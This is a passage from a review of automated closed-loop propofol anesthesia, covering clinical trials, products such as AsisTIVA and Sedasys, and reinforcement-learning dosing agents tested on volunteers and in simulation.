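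The largest test of a three-drug system came from Japan. In *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues (2023) randomized 123 patients at five hospitals to either AsisTIVA, a program sold by Nihon Kohden, or manual control. Three dropped out before surgery, leaving 60 in each group. Sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation were all adequate for 87.2 percent of the operation under AsisTIVA and 65.2 percent under manual control. The trial was designed to show only that AsisTIVA was not worse than manual control by more than 5 percentage points. Nagata and colleagues say they chose this aim partly to avoid making anesthesiologists anxious about their jobs.

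The 22-point gap looks large partly because adequate relaxation was defined narrowly. A monitor sends four electrical pulses to a nerve and counts the resulting twitches, and any count other than one was a failure. Pain relief was adequate nearly all the time in both groups, so the difference came from sedation and relaxation. Nagata and colleagues consider relaxation the less important of the two, and many operations do not need it to be constant.

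The averages don't show two hazards that arose in the automatic group. One patient spent much of the operation with BIS below 35 because AsisTIVA's minimum propofol concentration, meant to prevent awareness, was too high for this patient. Another was excluded from the analysis because someone had set up the remifentanil and rocuronium pumps in reverse order, an error that can give each drug at the other's dose even when the controller calculates both correctly. According to the regulator's review of the trial, staff found the mistake before they placed the breathing tube.

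### Pooled results

Three meta-analyses have combined trials like these. *Clinical Performance and Safety of Closed-Loop Systems* (2017) covered 36 trials of automated care, 15 of them in anesthesia. In the anesthesia trials, closed-loop control increased the percentage of time in range by 11.7 to 23.1 points (95 percent confidence interval). Results varied far more between trials than chance would explain, so the average does not predict what a particular hospital would gain.

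The newest meta-analysis, by Felippe and colleagues, appeared in April 2026 and pooled 17 trials with 1,898 patients. Eichhorn's (2026) *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* reports that closed loops increased the time within 10 points of the BIS target by 17.6 percent and reduced the time below 40, with no change in the time above 60. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* puts the gain at about 20 extra minutes in range during a two-hour operation.

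Tighter control of BIS with automated delivery is therefore well established. Several teams have found it with different algorithms, in adults and children, and on three continents if McSleepy's preliminary results are included. The main uncertainty is the size of the improvement, which ranges from a few percentage points to more than 25.

The evidence does not show that closed loops save propofol. The dose was similar in both CONCERT-CL trials, and Eichhorn reports no difference in the 2026 analysis. Patients do wake slightly sooner on average with closed loops. In the 2026 analysis, doctors could remove the breathing tube 1.7 minutes sooner, according to Medical Dialogues. *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration* (Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, 2024) found that recovery after propofol was 1.3 minutes faster, but rated most of the trials at moderate or high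 risk of bias and the certainty of most results as low or very low. Even if real, a gain of a minute or two matters little to a patient and probably not much to an operating room's schedule.

### Harms to patients

Some small trials suggested that closed-loop systems protect the circulation. Hemmerling and colleagues cite a trial of 44 patients having open-heart surgery, in which those under CLADS had less hypotension and needed less phenylephrine. The pooled analysis of 2026 found no difference in the use of drugs that raise blood pressure. The Japanese trial recorded at least one adverse event in 54 of 60 patients under automatic control and in all 60 under manual control, but it counted every event up to 48 hours after surgery, whatever the cause, and none of the events was serious.

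Awareness is too rare for trials of this size to detect a difference. If 1 patient in 1,000 has awareness under manual control, a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that automation halved the rate. The 17 trials in the 2026 analysis had fewer than 2,000 patients in total. Finding no increase in time with BIS above 60 is reassuring, but it does not rule out an increase in awareness.

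Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test of a benefit that patients might notice, reported in *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*. They recruited 90 patients aged 60 or over at a Brussels hospital. For half of them, three independent controllers managed the anesthetic (with the French dual-loop algorithm), the intravenous fluids and the ventilator. The main outcome was how much patients' scores on a 30-point test of memory, attention and other mental abilities had changed a week after surgery.

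The median change was −1 point under manual care and 0 under the controllers, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.033). There was also a difference at three months. However, the two groups had not started out quite equal, and when Joosten and colleagues adjusted for each patient's score before surgery, the difference at one week shrank to 0.7 points and was no longer significant (P = 0.14). More specific cognitive tests showed no difference. The median score was 27 in both groups before surgery and at both later tests. The investigators have since agreed that their results could mean automation had no effect.

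Even a clear result would have been hard to attribute to the anesthetic controller. Patients under automatic care spent less time with BIS below 40, but they also had a lower fluid balance and more normal carbon dioxide levels, either of which might affect the brain. They also received less propofol and more remifentanil.

No trial has established that a conventional closed loop reduces harm to patients. Some argue indirectly that closed loops must help because they prevent deep anesthesia, which observational studies link to complications. But Payne, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Depth of anaesthesia and mortality after cardiac or noncardiac surgery*, note that recent randomized trials found no reduction in deaths when doctors used processed EEG to guide lighter anesthesia. If doctors do not lower mortality by tracking the EEG index more closely, we cannot assume that automation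 will.

### BIS as both target and yardstick

In most of these trials, BIS is both the variable the machine controls and the measure of its success. Suppose facial muscle activity adds 8 points to a patient's reading. The controller gives more propofol until the reading returns to the target of 50. Its measured error is then zero, but the patient is as deeply anesthetized as someone with a true BIS of 42. An anesthesiologist who recognized the artifact and left the dose alone would have a reading of 58 and an error of 16 percent, while giving the better anesthetic.

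The comparison is still fair despite this objection, because both sides usually had the same BIS target. The trials show that computers keep BIS closer to that target, but showing that this is good for the patient requires an outcome the controller does not observe. The CLADS trial offers modest independent support from one such outcome, heart rate, which stayed within 25 percent of its starting value for a median of 95 percent of the time under CLADS and 90 percent under manual control.

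The anesthesiologist always knows whether a computer is giving the propofol, and this lack of blinding affects some outcomes more than others. A BIS recording depends little on opinion, but deciding when to remove a breathing tube takes judgment, and the expectations of whoever decides could easily account for a difference of one or two minutes. Anesthesiologists in the manual group might also try harder than usual because researchers are recording them, which would make the machine look worse than it is.

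In the Brussels trial, the patients and the people who tested them did not know who had received automated care. But three of the investigators managed every patient in the automated group, and other anesthesiologists managed the rest, so any difference between the groups may be partly due to the doctors. Joosten and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that few others could have operated three new systems at once. They also disclose that one author co-founded MedSteer, a Paris company that develops drug delivery guided by brain activity, and that two others part-owned the developer of the fluid controller. Neither company paid for the study.

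Anesthesiologists also intervened in the automatic groups. In Brussels, they overrode the upper limit on propofol in 9 of the 45 patients and the limit on remifentanil in 13. The trials therefore tested automated control under expert supervision, and provide little evidence of how it would perform alone.

Closed loops may save anesthesiologists work, but they may also weaken supervision. CONCERT-CL changed the propofol target about 32 times an hour in adults, compared with 7 times for the anesthesiologists. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment by Dussaussoy and co-workers in which anesthesiologists looked at the monitors and pumps less often when a closed loop was running. Anesthesiologists could use the time saved to attend to the patient's circulation or the surgery, but they may also be slower to notice that the machine has failed.

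### Sedasys

Sedasys, the best-known commercial attempt, automated much less than these systems. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, designed it so that teams performing colonoscopies and upper endoscopies could sedate patients with propofol without an anesthesiologist giving the drug. A clinician set the infusion rate. The machine monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure, and periodically prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. It reduced or stopped the infusion if the patient stopped responding or the oxygen level fell.

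Sedasys could lower the propofol dose on its own but not raise it, and it had no EEG sensor, so it could not hold a patient at a chosen depth of sedation. This design suited light sedation, where the main danger is that the patient stops breathing, but it would not work in surgery, where too little propofol is also dangerous.

An advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supported Sedasys in 2009. The FDA rejected the device in 2010, then approved it in 2013 after an appeal, for minimal to moderate sedation of relatively healthy adults, with an anesthesia professional immediately available. Johnson & Johnson announced in 2016 that it would stop selling Sedasys, citing weak sales. Anesthesiologists had opposed the device from early on. Doctors could not use it for sicker patients, and some who tried it wanted deeper sedation than it allowed.

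### Products in December 2026

Sedasys was meant to save the cost of an anesthesiologist, but a closed loop for general anesthesia would still need a specialist in the room to manage the airway, the circulation and the machine itself. The hospital would pay for a pump, a monitor and software in return for steadier BIS, which nobody has shown to improve outcomes. This is probably a large part of why there are so few products, along with the cost of proving safety to a regulator.

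Inhaled anesthetics are easier to automate. TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026*, an October 2026 interview with the cardiac anesthesiologist Shahid Ali, describes end-tidal control, which is now available in the United States. The anesthesiologist chooses a dose in age-adjusted MAC, a unit based on the concentration that keeps half of patients from moving in response to surgery. The machine adjusts the vapor and the flow of fresh gas, and it switches itself off if conditions become unsafe. Ali says end-tidal control also greatly reduces emissions because it can run at low gas flows.

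End-tidal control is a true closed loop, but the machine measures and controls the drug concentration at the end of each breath, not the drug's effect on the brain. Propofol has no equivalent measurement in routine use, so TCI pumps estimate its concentration with a model. These pumps are common outside the United States but still lack FDA approval, according to TopMedTalk. The lack of approval is also an obstacle for closed-loop systems, since the French system, CONCERT-CL and AsisTIVA all work by setting a target concentration.

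Japan has gone furthest in bringing automated propofol delivery to market. *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022), from Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), recommended approval of Nihon Kohden's software based on the trial by Nagata's team. The company said it developed the software because of a shortage of specialists, with about 11,700 anesthesiologists for 2.38 million general anesthetics a year, or roughly 200 each. According to AMED, the government agency that funded the work, the software went on sale in July 2023.

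PMDA found the software effective but the safety data limited. Most of the operations in the trial were short, and only two patients in the automatic group had severe systemic disease. The approval therefore does not cover the sickest patients, pregnant patients or heart surgery. Users must be trained anesthesiologists, and Nihon Kohden must collect data on routine use for four years and eight months. PMDA also objected to the proposed name, "Robotic Anesthesia Software", because people might think a robot could replace the anesthesiologist. The final name describes the product as assisting with intravenous anesthesia.

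Use of AsisTIVA has spread slowly. In *Anesthesia management using ROP-1680 AsisTIVA*, Kawanishi, Yonezawa and colleagues (2025) list three universities certified to use it: Tohoku, Tokushima and Fukui, where it originated. They call it the only automated program to have achieved both practical and commercial viability.

Regulatory status elsewhere is less clear. Chinese hospitals have used closed-loop pumps from at least two domestic makers, Veryark and Beijing Silugao. In *Effects of different depth of anesthesia on perioperative inflammatory reaction*, every patient received propofol from a Silugao closed-loop pump. Use in research does not prove that the Chinese regulator has authorized automatic dosing for routine care. It is also uncertain whether any closed-loop propofol system is authorized in Europe. None is known to have FDA authorization for general anesthesia.

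No authorized product is known to use a controller that learned its dosing policy. AsisTIVA comes closest because, like the Ghent controller, it repeatedly refits the dose-effect curve to the patient's own BIS readings. But the refitting only estimates the patient's sensitivity to the drug. People wrote the rule that turns this estimate into a dose, and the rule is the same for every patient. Reinforcement learning has come as far as a planned clinical comparison. The trial registration *Evaluation of Closed-loop TIVA Propofol, Sufentanil and Ketamine Guided by BIS Monitor* (2013) proposed to test a reinforcement learning controller against manual dosing and inhaled anesthesia.

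## Tabular reinforcement learning and the volunteer study, 2004 to 2014

In every system described so far, people wrote the rule that turns a measurement into a dose. Reinforcement learning (RL) produces that rule by trial and error. A program called the agent tries doses, receives a score for each result and gradually shifts toward the doses that lead to better scores. The tutorial *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach* (2023), which uses propofol dosing as an example, describes RL as drawing on two older fields, optimal control and the psychology of animal learning.

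The first RL agent to give people propofol came from Brett Moore and Larry Pyeatt, computer scientists at Texas Tech University, and Anthony Doufas, an anesthesiologist at Stanford. They built it in simulation, changed it after it made BIS oscillate in pilot volunteers, and then used it to anesthetize 15 healthy people.

### States, actions and rewards

The group modeled the task as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical form for RL. At each step the agent observes a state, here how far the patient is from the target, and chooses an action, here an infusion rate. The patient then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that grades the result. A policy assigns an action to every state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

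The best policy is the one with the highest return, the sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

return = r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, each reward counts half as much as the one before it.

In all the group's agents, the reward was minus the absolute BIS error. With a target of 50, a reading of 42 (too deep) and a reading of 58 (too light) both earned −8, so the reward penalized errors in either direction equally.

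### An agent for intensive care

Moore, Sinzinger and colleagues described the first version of their agent in *Intelligent Control of Closed-Loop Sedation in Simulated ICU Patients* (2004). It had five inputs: the BIS error and the amounts of propofol in the blood, the fast tissues, the slow tissues and the effect site. A model inside the agent calculated the four propofol amounts from past doses. Every ten seconds, the agent chose one of six infusion rates.

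The team compared the agent with a PID controller on three schedules, one with a constant BIS target of 50 and two with changing targets. They measured root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight. The agent's errors were 4.1, 6.7 and 13.7 BIS points, and the PID controller's were 4.9, 7.3 and 17.6. The third schedule alternated between targets of 40 and 94, and much of the error on it was unavoidable because the patient took time to clear the drug.

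The comparison favored the agent because its internal model matched the simulated patient exactly. This gave the agent the true drug level in each compartment, which no controller has in a real patient, while the PID controller received only BIS. Every simulated patient weighed 70 kg and had an average response to the drug, and BIS fell linearly with concentration instead of following an S-curve.

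Moore and colleagues argued that a provably optimal controller is appealing where lives depend on it. Q-learning, the algorithm they used, provably converges to the optimal policy when it stores its estimates in a table. But that policy is guaranteed to be optimal only for the simulated patient, not for anyone who responds differently.

### The agent that dosed volunteers

Every five seconds, the later agent chose one of 15 infusion rates based only on the BIS error and its change over 15 seconds. It had no internal drug model. The rates ranged from 0 to 6 mL a minute, or 0 to 60 mg of propofol a minute at the usual strength of 10 mg/mL, in steps of 1 mg at the low end and 10 mg at the high end.

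An earlier version had sometimes made BIS oscillate in pilot volunteers. Moore and colleagues suspected the software filters that removed noise from BIS, because the filters' delay added to the drug's lag of about two and a half minutes. They replaced the heavy filtering with fuzzy membership functions, like those described earlier for rule-based controllers. Each of the two inputs has a degree of membership in "negative", "zero" and "positive", which makes six features.

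Suppose membership in "positive" rises linearly from 0 at no error to 1 at an error of 20 points, while membership in "zero" falls from 1 to 0. An error of 7 points is then 0.35 positive, 0.65 zero and 0 negative. If the change in error uses a scale of 10 points, a fall of 2.5 points is 0.25 negative, 0.75 zero and 0 positive.

Q-learning with a table needs discrete states, so the designers divided each feature into ten equal bins. Six features with ten bins each give a million possible states. The full table stores a value for each of the 15 rates in every state, or 15 million numbers. Most are never used because all six features come from two inputs. With the triangular shapes in this example, only about 400 states can occur, each covering 2 points of error and 1 point of change.

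After training, the controller is a fixed chart that gives one infusion rate for each combination of error and trend. This makes it a nonlinear proportional-derivative controller, without an integral term. Suppose one patient needs 6 mg/min to stay at the target and another needs 12. The chart can keep both close to it only by giving the two rates at slightly different errors, so the rate has to change steeply near the target.

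The two inputs also omit the drug already given. A patient who has just received a large dose and one on a long, steady infusion can show the same error and trend, so the agent would give both the same rate. The next state depends on history that the agent does not have, which breaks the Markov assumption. Moore and colleagues acknowledged the problem and called propofol control "a textbook example of a partially observable control process".

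### A Q-learning update by hand

Each number in the table, written Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best available actions afterwards. After every step, the algorithm moves one estimate closer to what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in that state. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Training began with α at 0.2 and γ at 0.69.

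Suppose BIS is 58, the target is 50 and the agent chooses 2 mL/min. The table's estimate for that choice is −20. The reward is −8, and five seconds later the best estimate in the new state is −15. The update gives

−20 + 0.2·[−8 + 0.69·(−15) + 20] = −20 + 0.2·1.65 = −19.67

The outcome was slightly better than the old estimate for 2 mL/min, so that estimate rises by a fifth of the difference. If the estimate for 1 mL/min in the same state is −19.9, this one update changes the policy, because 2 mL/min now has the higher value.

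The group used a faster variant, Q(λ), which also passes part of each correction back to earlier choices. With λ at 0.8, the previous choice receives 0.69 × 0.8, or 55 percent, of the correction, and the one before it receives 30 percent. During training, the agent picked a random rate about once in a hundred choices so it would sometimes try doses that looked worse.

Q-learning is "model-free", meaning that the algorithm itself contains no drug equations, but the agent learned entirely from a simulated patient built on such equations. Its policy therefore reflects the same population models that a model-predictive controller uses, including any errors in them.

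### How far ahead the agent looks

A discount factor of 0.69 is very low for a drug this slow. In the model the group used for training, a dose has its greatest effect on BIS after about 2.6 minutes, or roughly 32 steps of five seconds. A reward 32 steps away has a weight of 0.69³², or about 7 in a million.

BIS begins to respond much earlier than that. The table uses a simplified version of the training patient, in which the blood concentration falls by a single exponential at 0.74 per minute and ke0 is 0.17 per minute. The peak also comes at 2.6 minutes with these constants.

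| Time after a dose | Rise at effect site (% of peak) | Weight of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 9 | 0.69 |
| 15 seconds | 26 | 0.33 |
| 30 seconds | 46 | 0.11 |
| 1 minute | 74 | 0.012 |
| 2 minutes 40 seconds | 100 | 0.000007 |

The agent can learn from the early rewards that more propofol lowers BIS, but those rewards carry almost no information about an overshoot two minutes later. Longer training would not help, because the weights are part of the objective the agent maximizes. The trend input partly compensates, since a BIS that is already falling fast will probably be lower in the next few readings, which still carry weight. The problem is worse with real monitors, which average each reading over at least 15 seconds. The training model included the monitor's delay in ke0, so the simulated BIS started to move at once.

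The 2004 agent gave more weight to later rewards. It used a γ of 0.80 and ten-second steps, and its simulated patient responded faster, with the drug's effect peaking after about 95 seconds. A reward at peak effect therefore kept about 12 percent of its weight.

The group gave little justification for either value. In 2004 they reported that experimentation had favored 0.80. In their main account of the volunteer study, they refer readers to a 2011 companion paper for a discussion of 0.69. They also suggest a related method, R-learning, as a possible improvement, and describe it as maximizing returns over a window of time.

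### Training and simulated tests

The agent trained on a single standard patient, a 21-year-old man 170 cm tall and weighing 75 kg. Only his ke0 varied, by up to 25% in either direction, and the agent did not receive its value. Each episode began with a random BIS target and random amounts of propofol already in the body, so the agent encountered states it might not have reached by itself. An episode lasted 1,000 choices, or about 83 minutes of simulated time.

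Whenever the policy had almost stopped changing, the program halved α and continued training, until α was 0.00001 or less. This took 50 million episodes, or nearly 8,000 years of simulated anesthesia, which a desktop computer completed in about a week. The group trained the agent only in simulation because its doses were arbitrary during the early episodes.

Moore and colleagues tested the finished policy on 1,000 simulated patients who differed in age, sex, size, ke0 and sensitivity to propofol. Each episode lasted four hours, with 80 minutes at each of the BIS targets 40, 50 and 60, in random order. Random disturbances imitated the effects of surgery. Four in five disturbances pushed the patient toward waking, and the rest deepened hypnosis, as an extra dose of opioid might. The BIS readings also contained random noise.

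The median patient had an MDAPE of 3.3 percent and a wobble of 3.3 percent, and spent 82 percent of the time within 5 BIS points of the target. All three results met the group's goals. The program simulated differences in sensitivity by adding a constant to BIS, which shifts the dose-effect curve up or down without making it steeper. The simulation was therefore a weak test of whether the agent would oscillate in a patient whose BIS responds more sharply to each milligram. Moore and colleagues noted that they had not verified how realistic their model of patient differences was.

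*Reinforcement Learning Versus Proportional-Integral-Derivative Control of Hypnosis in a Simulated Intraoperative Patient* (Moore, Quasny and Doufas, 2011) compared RL with PID control, also on 1,000 simulated patients each. The table gives the results during maintenance.

| | RL | PID |
|---|---|---|
| Median performance error, MDPE (%) | −1 | −8.5 |
| MDAPE (%) | 3.75 | 8.6 |
| Time within 5 BIS points of target (%) | 80 | 57 |

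The worst-controlled patient under RL had an MDAPE almost half that of the worst-controlled patient under PID. The RL agent induced anesthesia more slowly but overshot less and settled sooner.

The PID controller's bias of −8.5 percent means that, at a target of 50, BIS typically stayed about 4 points too low. The integral term should have removed this offset, so the PID controller may have been poorly tuned. If so, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of RL.

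### Fifteen volunteers

The human study took place at Stanford in 2008 and 2009. Stanford University's trial registration, *Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Control System for Administering Patient-Specific Anesthesia*, limited the study to people aged 18 to 45 who were not overweight, and excluded smokers, people who took opioids and anyone who had more than two alcoholic drinks a day. The registration lists an estimated enrollment of 35, but the published results cover 15 people. In their first report on those 15, in 2010, Moore and colleagues mention preliminary studies in other volunteers but do not say how many.

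The 11 men and 4 women were 18 to 26 years old, with an average age of 20.7, so they closely resembled the simulated man on whom the agent had trained. An anesthesiologist started the agent with a BIS target of 40 or 60, chosen at random. Once BIS reached the target, the agent held it there for 15 minutes without stimulation. The researchers then gave a painful electrical stimulus to the thigh, in place of an incision, and let the agent continue for another 15 minutes. They repeated the procedure at the other target. The volunteers received no opioid, so only propofol blunted their response to the stimulus.

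BIS clearly rose after the stimulus in 5 of the 15 volunteers at a target of 40 and in 8 at a target of 60. The agent brought it back each time. During the sessions at 40, one volunteer coughed repeatedly and later admitted to having a cold, and another's session was cut short because someone had set up the pump incorrectly after changing the syringe.

Moore and colleagues published a table of each volunteer's scores and a summary table, and the two do not agree. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is from their summary, and the second is recalculated from the individual scores. The figures are means across volunteers, except for time within 5 points, which is a median.

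| Score | Goal | Target 40 | Target 60 | Both targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAPE (%) | 7.5 or less | 7.4 / 9.5 | 2.8 / 3.4 | 5.1 / 6.5 |
| Wobble (%) | 5 or less | 6.2 / 8.6 | 2.6 / 3.2 | 4.5 / 5.9 |
| Root-mean-square error (BIS points) | 5 or less | 4.5 / 5.8 | 2.9 / 3.7 | 3.7 / 4.8 |
| Time within 5 BIS points (%) | 80 or more | 79.0 / 67.2 | 92.8 / 89.1 | 85.5 / 76.1 |

The recalculated figures are worse in every cell. The 2010 report has the same discrepancy. It gives a mean of 82.9 percent for time within 5 points at both targets, but the individual scores average 74.0 percent. The summary also gives the volunteers' mean weight as 72.2 kg, but the individual weights average 67.2 kg. The papers do not explain these differences.

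The study's conclusion depends on which figures are used. According to the summary, the agent met every goal for the two targets combined and narrowly missed two at a target of 40. By the individual scores, it missed two of the table's four goals for the two targets combined and all four at a target of 40. Only 4 of the 15 volunteers spent at least 80 percent of the time within 5 points of the target. Excluding the volunteer who coughed lowers the recalculated MDAPE at a target of 40 only from 9.5 to 9.0 percent.

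The recalculated overall MDAPE of 6.5 percent is still respectable. Absalom's PID system had a higher MDAPE, 8.0 percent, in ten orthopedic patients, but they were having surgery, while the volunteers had only two brief stimuli. The volunteer study had no control group, so it cannot show that RL did better than another controller or an anesthesiologist would have done in the same people.

Control was worse at the deeper target in both sets of figures. Part of the gap arises because errors were scored as a percentage of the target, but the root-mean-square error in BIS points was also more than 50% larger. Moore and colleagues attributed the worse control to the flatter dose-effect curve at greater depth and the larger amount of drug stored in the tissues.

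The agent could not allow for either effect, because an error of 5 points gave it the same input at both targets. Moore and colleagues proposed adding the BIS reading itself as an input. In a table, each added feature with ten bins would multiply the number of entries, already 15 million, by ten.

### Natural sleep

The agent also had trouble when the anesthesiologist raised the BIS target from 40 to 60. Five of the eight volunteers who underwent this change appeared to fall into natural sleep. In one session, the agent correctly stopped the infusion when the target rose. The drug model predicted that BIS would climb close to waking levels over the next ten minutes, peaking at 86.7, but the measured value stayed near 40. The researchers told the volunteer to wake up and briefly shook their shoulder. BIS then rose quickly to the predicted level, and the agent restarted the propofol.

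All five volunteers needed this kind of help to reach the new target, and they took an average of 11.1 minutes. The other three did not need it and averaged 7.4 minutes. The seven volunteers whose target went down showed no signs of sleep and reached 40 in about 2.5 minutes. Even without sleep, moving to a lighter level took about three times as long as moving to a deeper one, because the pump could only stop while the drug wore off.

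Natural sleep is unlikely during an operation because of the noise and painful stimulation. The episodes matter more as an example of BIS falling for a reason other than propofol. The agent responded to the low readings by withholding the drug, which was harmless here. But if a patient's reading were low for another reason, such as hypothermia or a head injury, withholding propofol might leave the patient too lightly anesthetized. The drug model that the researchers ran alongside the agent showed the mismatch, but the agent did not receive its predictions.

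The scores do not reflect these delays, because the analysis excluded induction and changes of target.

### Slow induction and lost signals

Induction took about 12.5 minutes on average. This overstates the wait for unconsciousness, because the study counted induction as complete only when BIS had settled at the target. Induction was still very slow for an operating room, where an anesthesiologist gives a bolus and accepts some overshoot. At its maximum rate, the pump would deliver 150 mg, roughly a standard induction dose for these volunteers, in two and a half minutes, so the rate limit does not explain the delay.

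Moore and colleagues blamed the reward, which penalizes overshoot and so encourages a gentle approach. That explanation fits poorly with a discount factor of 0.69, which gives almost no weight to an overshoot two minutes away, and the papers do not resolve the discrepancy. As a remedy, Moore and colleagues proposed training separate agents for induction and maintenance, because the two phases have different goals.

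A more serious limitation was that the agent could not reliably handle a prolonged loss of the BIS signal. Electrodes come loose and electrocautery can drown out the EEG signal, so any system used in surgery needs a plan for this. The agent chose its dose from the BIS error alone and had no drug model to fall back on when the readings stopped. Moore and colleagues described it as one component of a larger, more robust system, which they had not built.

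### Why the policy stayed fixed

The agent used one fixed policy for all the volunteers and did not learn from them. Moore and colleagues considered letting it continue to learn during treatment, but decided that a fixed policy would be easier to defend to the ethics board. A board can review a policy that will not change, and simulated tests apply to the exact policy that the volunteers receive. The researchers expected regulators to require less of a fixed system for the same reason.

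This complicates the paper's description of the agent as "patient-specific". As evidence, Moore and colleagues show two volunteers, one more sensitive to propofol than the drug model predicted and one less sensitive. The agent kept both close to the target. But any feedback controller, even a PID controller with constant gains, does this to some extent because it responds to the measured error whatever the cause. The agent adjusted the dose to each person without learning anything about them, whereas the Ghent controller re-estimates each patient's dose-effect curve during treatment.

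### Later attempts to use RL in people

Moore and colleagues named surgical patients as the next step, but the Texas Tech group first returned to simulation to address incomplete information. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process for Closed-Loop Anesthesia Control* (Borera, Moore and Pyeatt, 2012) describes a controller that keeps a collection of possible patients, each with different compartment volumes and clearance rates, instead of treating the BIS reading as the patient's state. The controller gives more weight to the possible patients that fit the readings so far. At each step, it simulates many sequences of doses and readings for these patients, then chooses the infusion rate with the best average result.

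This design includes the missing history. It simulates ahead from the patient's current condition, so it resembles model-predictive control more than it does the volunteer agent. It needs no noise filter and can choose among 43 infusion rates, holding each for 15 to 45 seconds, with shorter holds for higher rates as a precaution. The dissertation *Applying partially observable Markov decision processes to anesthesia control* tested the approach on 1,000 simulated patients.

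RL has come closest to surgery in the comparison registered in 2013, mentioned in the previous section. Veeva's *Evaluation of closed loop TIVA propofol sufentanil and ketamine guided by BIS*, a copy of the registration, lists outcomes that patients would notice, including nausea and vomiting, pain, and the time until they could leave the recovery unit. These would have been more informative than more BIS scores. It is unclear whether the trial enrolled anyone, and no published results are known.

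Later researchers used neural networks to avoid the growth of the table, but worked only in simulation. Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020), in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained and tested their agent on simulated patients. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* (2025) summarizes three RL dosing studies from 2023 to 2025 and classifies them all as simulations. As of December 2026, no RL agent is known to have dosed a surgical patient, and the Stanford volunteers are the only people known to have received propofol from one.

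## Continuous and deep reinforcement learning in simulated patients, 2013 to 2026

The agent that dosed the Stanford volunteers already needed a table of 15 million numbers. Adding blood pressure, age and weight, in ten bins each, would make the table a thousand times larger, and the agent would have to try doses many times in each new state. An agent that uses a table also learns each state separately. Finding a good dose for an error of 9 points doesn't help it choose one for an error of 11 if that falls in the next bin, so neighboring states can end up with quite different doses. Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020), in *Automating Anaesthetic Delivery with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a talk for the Royal College of Anaesthetists, pointed to such jumps in the policy that Moore's group had published in 2011.

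Later researchers replaced the table with a function that computes a dose from any combination of inputs, using adjustable constants called weights. The simplest such function is a weighted sum, in which each extra input adds one weight. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units and can represent curves as well as straight lines. RL that uses a neural network is called deep RL. With four inputs, 128 units and two outputs, a network has (4 + 1)·128 + (128 + 1)·2 = 898 weights, and a fifth input adds only 128 more. Learning at an error of 9 points now also changes the agent's dose at an error of 11. However, an update that improves the dose in one state can worsen it in another, and the proof that tabular Q-learning converges no longer applies.

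The dose can be continuous too. Q-learning picks a dose by comparing the estimated value of every option, which is easy with 15 infusion rates but impossible with infinitely many. Actor-critic methods avoid this comparison by training two functions. The actor outputs a dose directly, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the patient's current state.

### A general policy, then a personal one

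Lowery and Faisal (2013), in *Towards efficient, personalized anesthesia using continuous reinforcement learning for propofol infusion control*, applied a method called the continuous actor-critic learning automaton. Its standard update begins with the critic. After each dose, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected:

δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the critic's estimate, and the other symbols mean the same as in Q-learning. If δ is positive, the dose turned out better than expected, and the actor's output A(s) moves toward the dose a that the agent gave:

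A(s) ← A(s) + α·(a − A(s))

Suppose the actor's output is 6 mg/min and the agent tries 8 instead. The critic's estimate is −30 for the original state and −25 for the new one, the reward is −6, and γ is 0.9. Then δ is −6 − 22.5 + 30 = 1.5. With a step size α of 0.1, the actor's output for the original state rises to 6.2 mg/min. If δ had been negative, the actor's output would have stayed at 6, because a bad result at 8 does not show that 4 would be better. The critic's estimate for the original state moves toward the observed result in either case.

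Lowery and Faisal trained the agent in two stages. In the "factory" stage, it learned a general policy from data on average patients. In the "personalization" stage, it could continue learning from one individual. The factory policy needed only 50 simulated operations, whereas the volunteer agent's table took 50 million episodes. They argued that an agent that learns this quickly could also adapt to changes in a patient during surgery.

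Under the update formula, the actor learns nothing when the agent gives exactly the dose the actor recommends, because a − A(s) is zero. To adapt to a patient, the agent must therefore sometimes give that patient a dose other than the one it estimates to be best.

In simulation, the agent used 9.4 percent less propofol than an on-off controller and had a root-mean-square error of 4.9, compared with 8.5 for the on-off controller. This shows that the agent works, but on-off control is a weak baseline because it oscillates, so the result is little evidence of how the agent would compare with a good conventional controller.

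### Adding blood pressure

Propofol lowers blood pressure as well as BIS, and none of the earlier RL agents took account of this. Padmanabhan, Meskin and Haddad (2015), in *Closed-loop control of anesthesia and mean arterial pressure using reinforcement learning*, designed a controller for intensive care that did. They kept Q-learning and its table, and kept the table small by combining the two errors into one number:

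e = √(8·(BIS error)² + (pressure error)²)

Both errors are percentages of their targets, which were 65 for BIS and 80 mmHg for mean arterial pressure. The researchers chose the weight of 8 by trial and error. They divided e into 13 levels for a BIS above the target and 7 for a BIS below it. With 20 possible infusion rates, the table had just 400 entries.

Combining the errors discards information that an anesthesiologist would want. One patient might have a BIS of 66 and a pressure of 64 mmHg, which gives an e of 20.5. Another might have a BIS of 70 and a pressure of 80 mmHg, which gives 21.8. Both values fall in the level from 15 to 25, so both patients receive the same infusion, even though the first, whose blood pressure is low, would be better off with less propofol and the second needs more.

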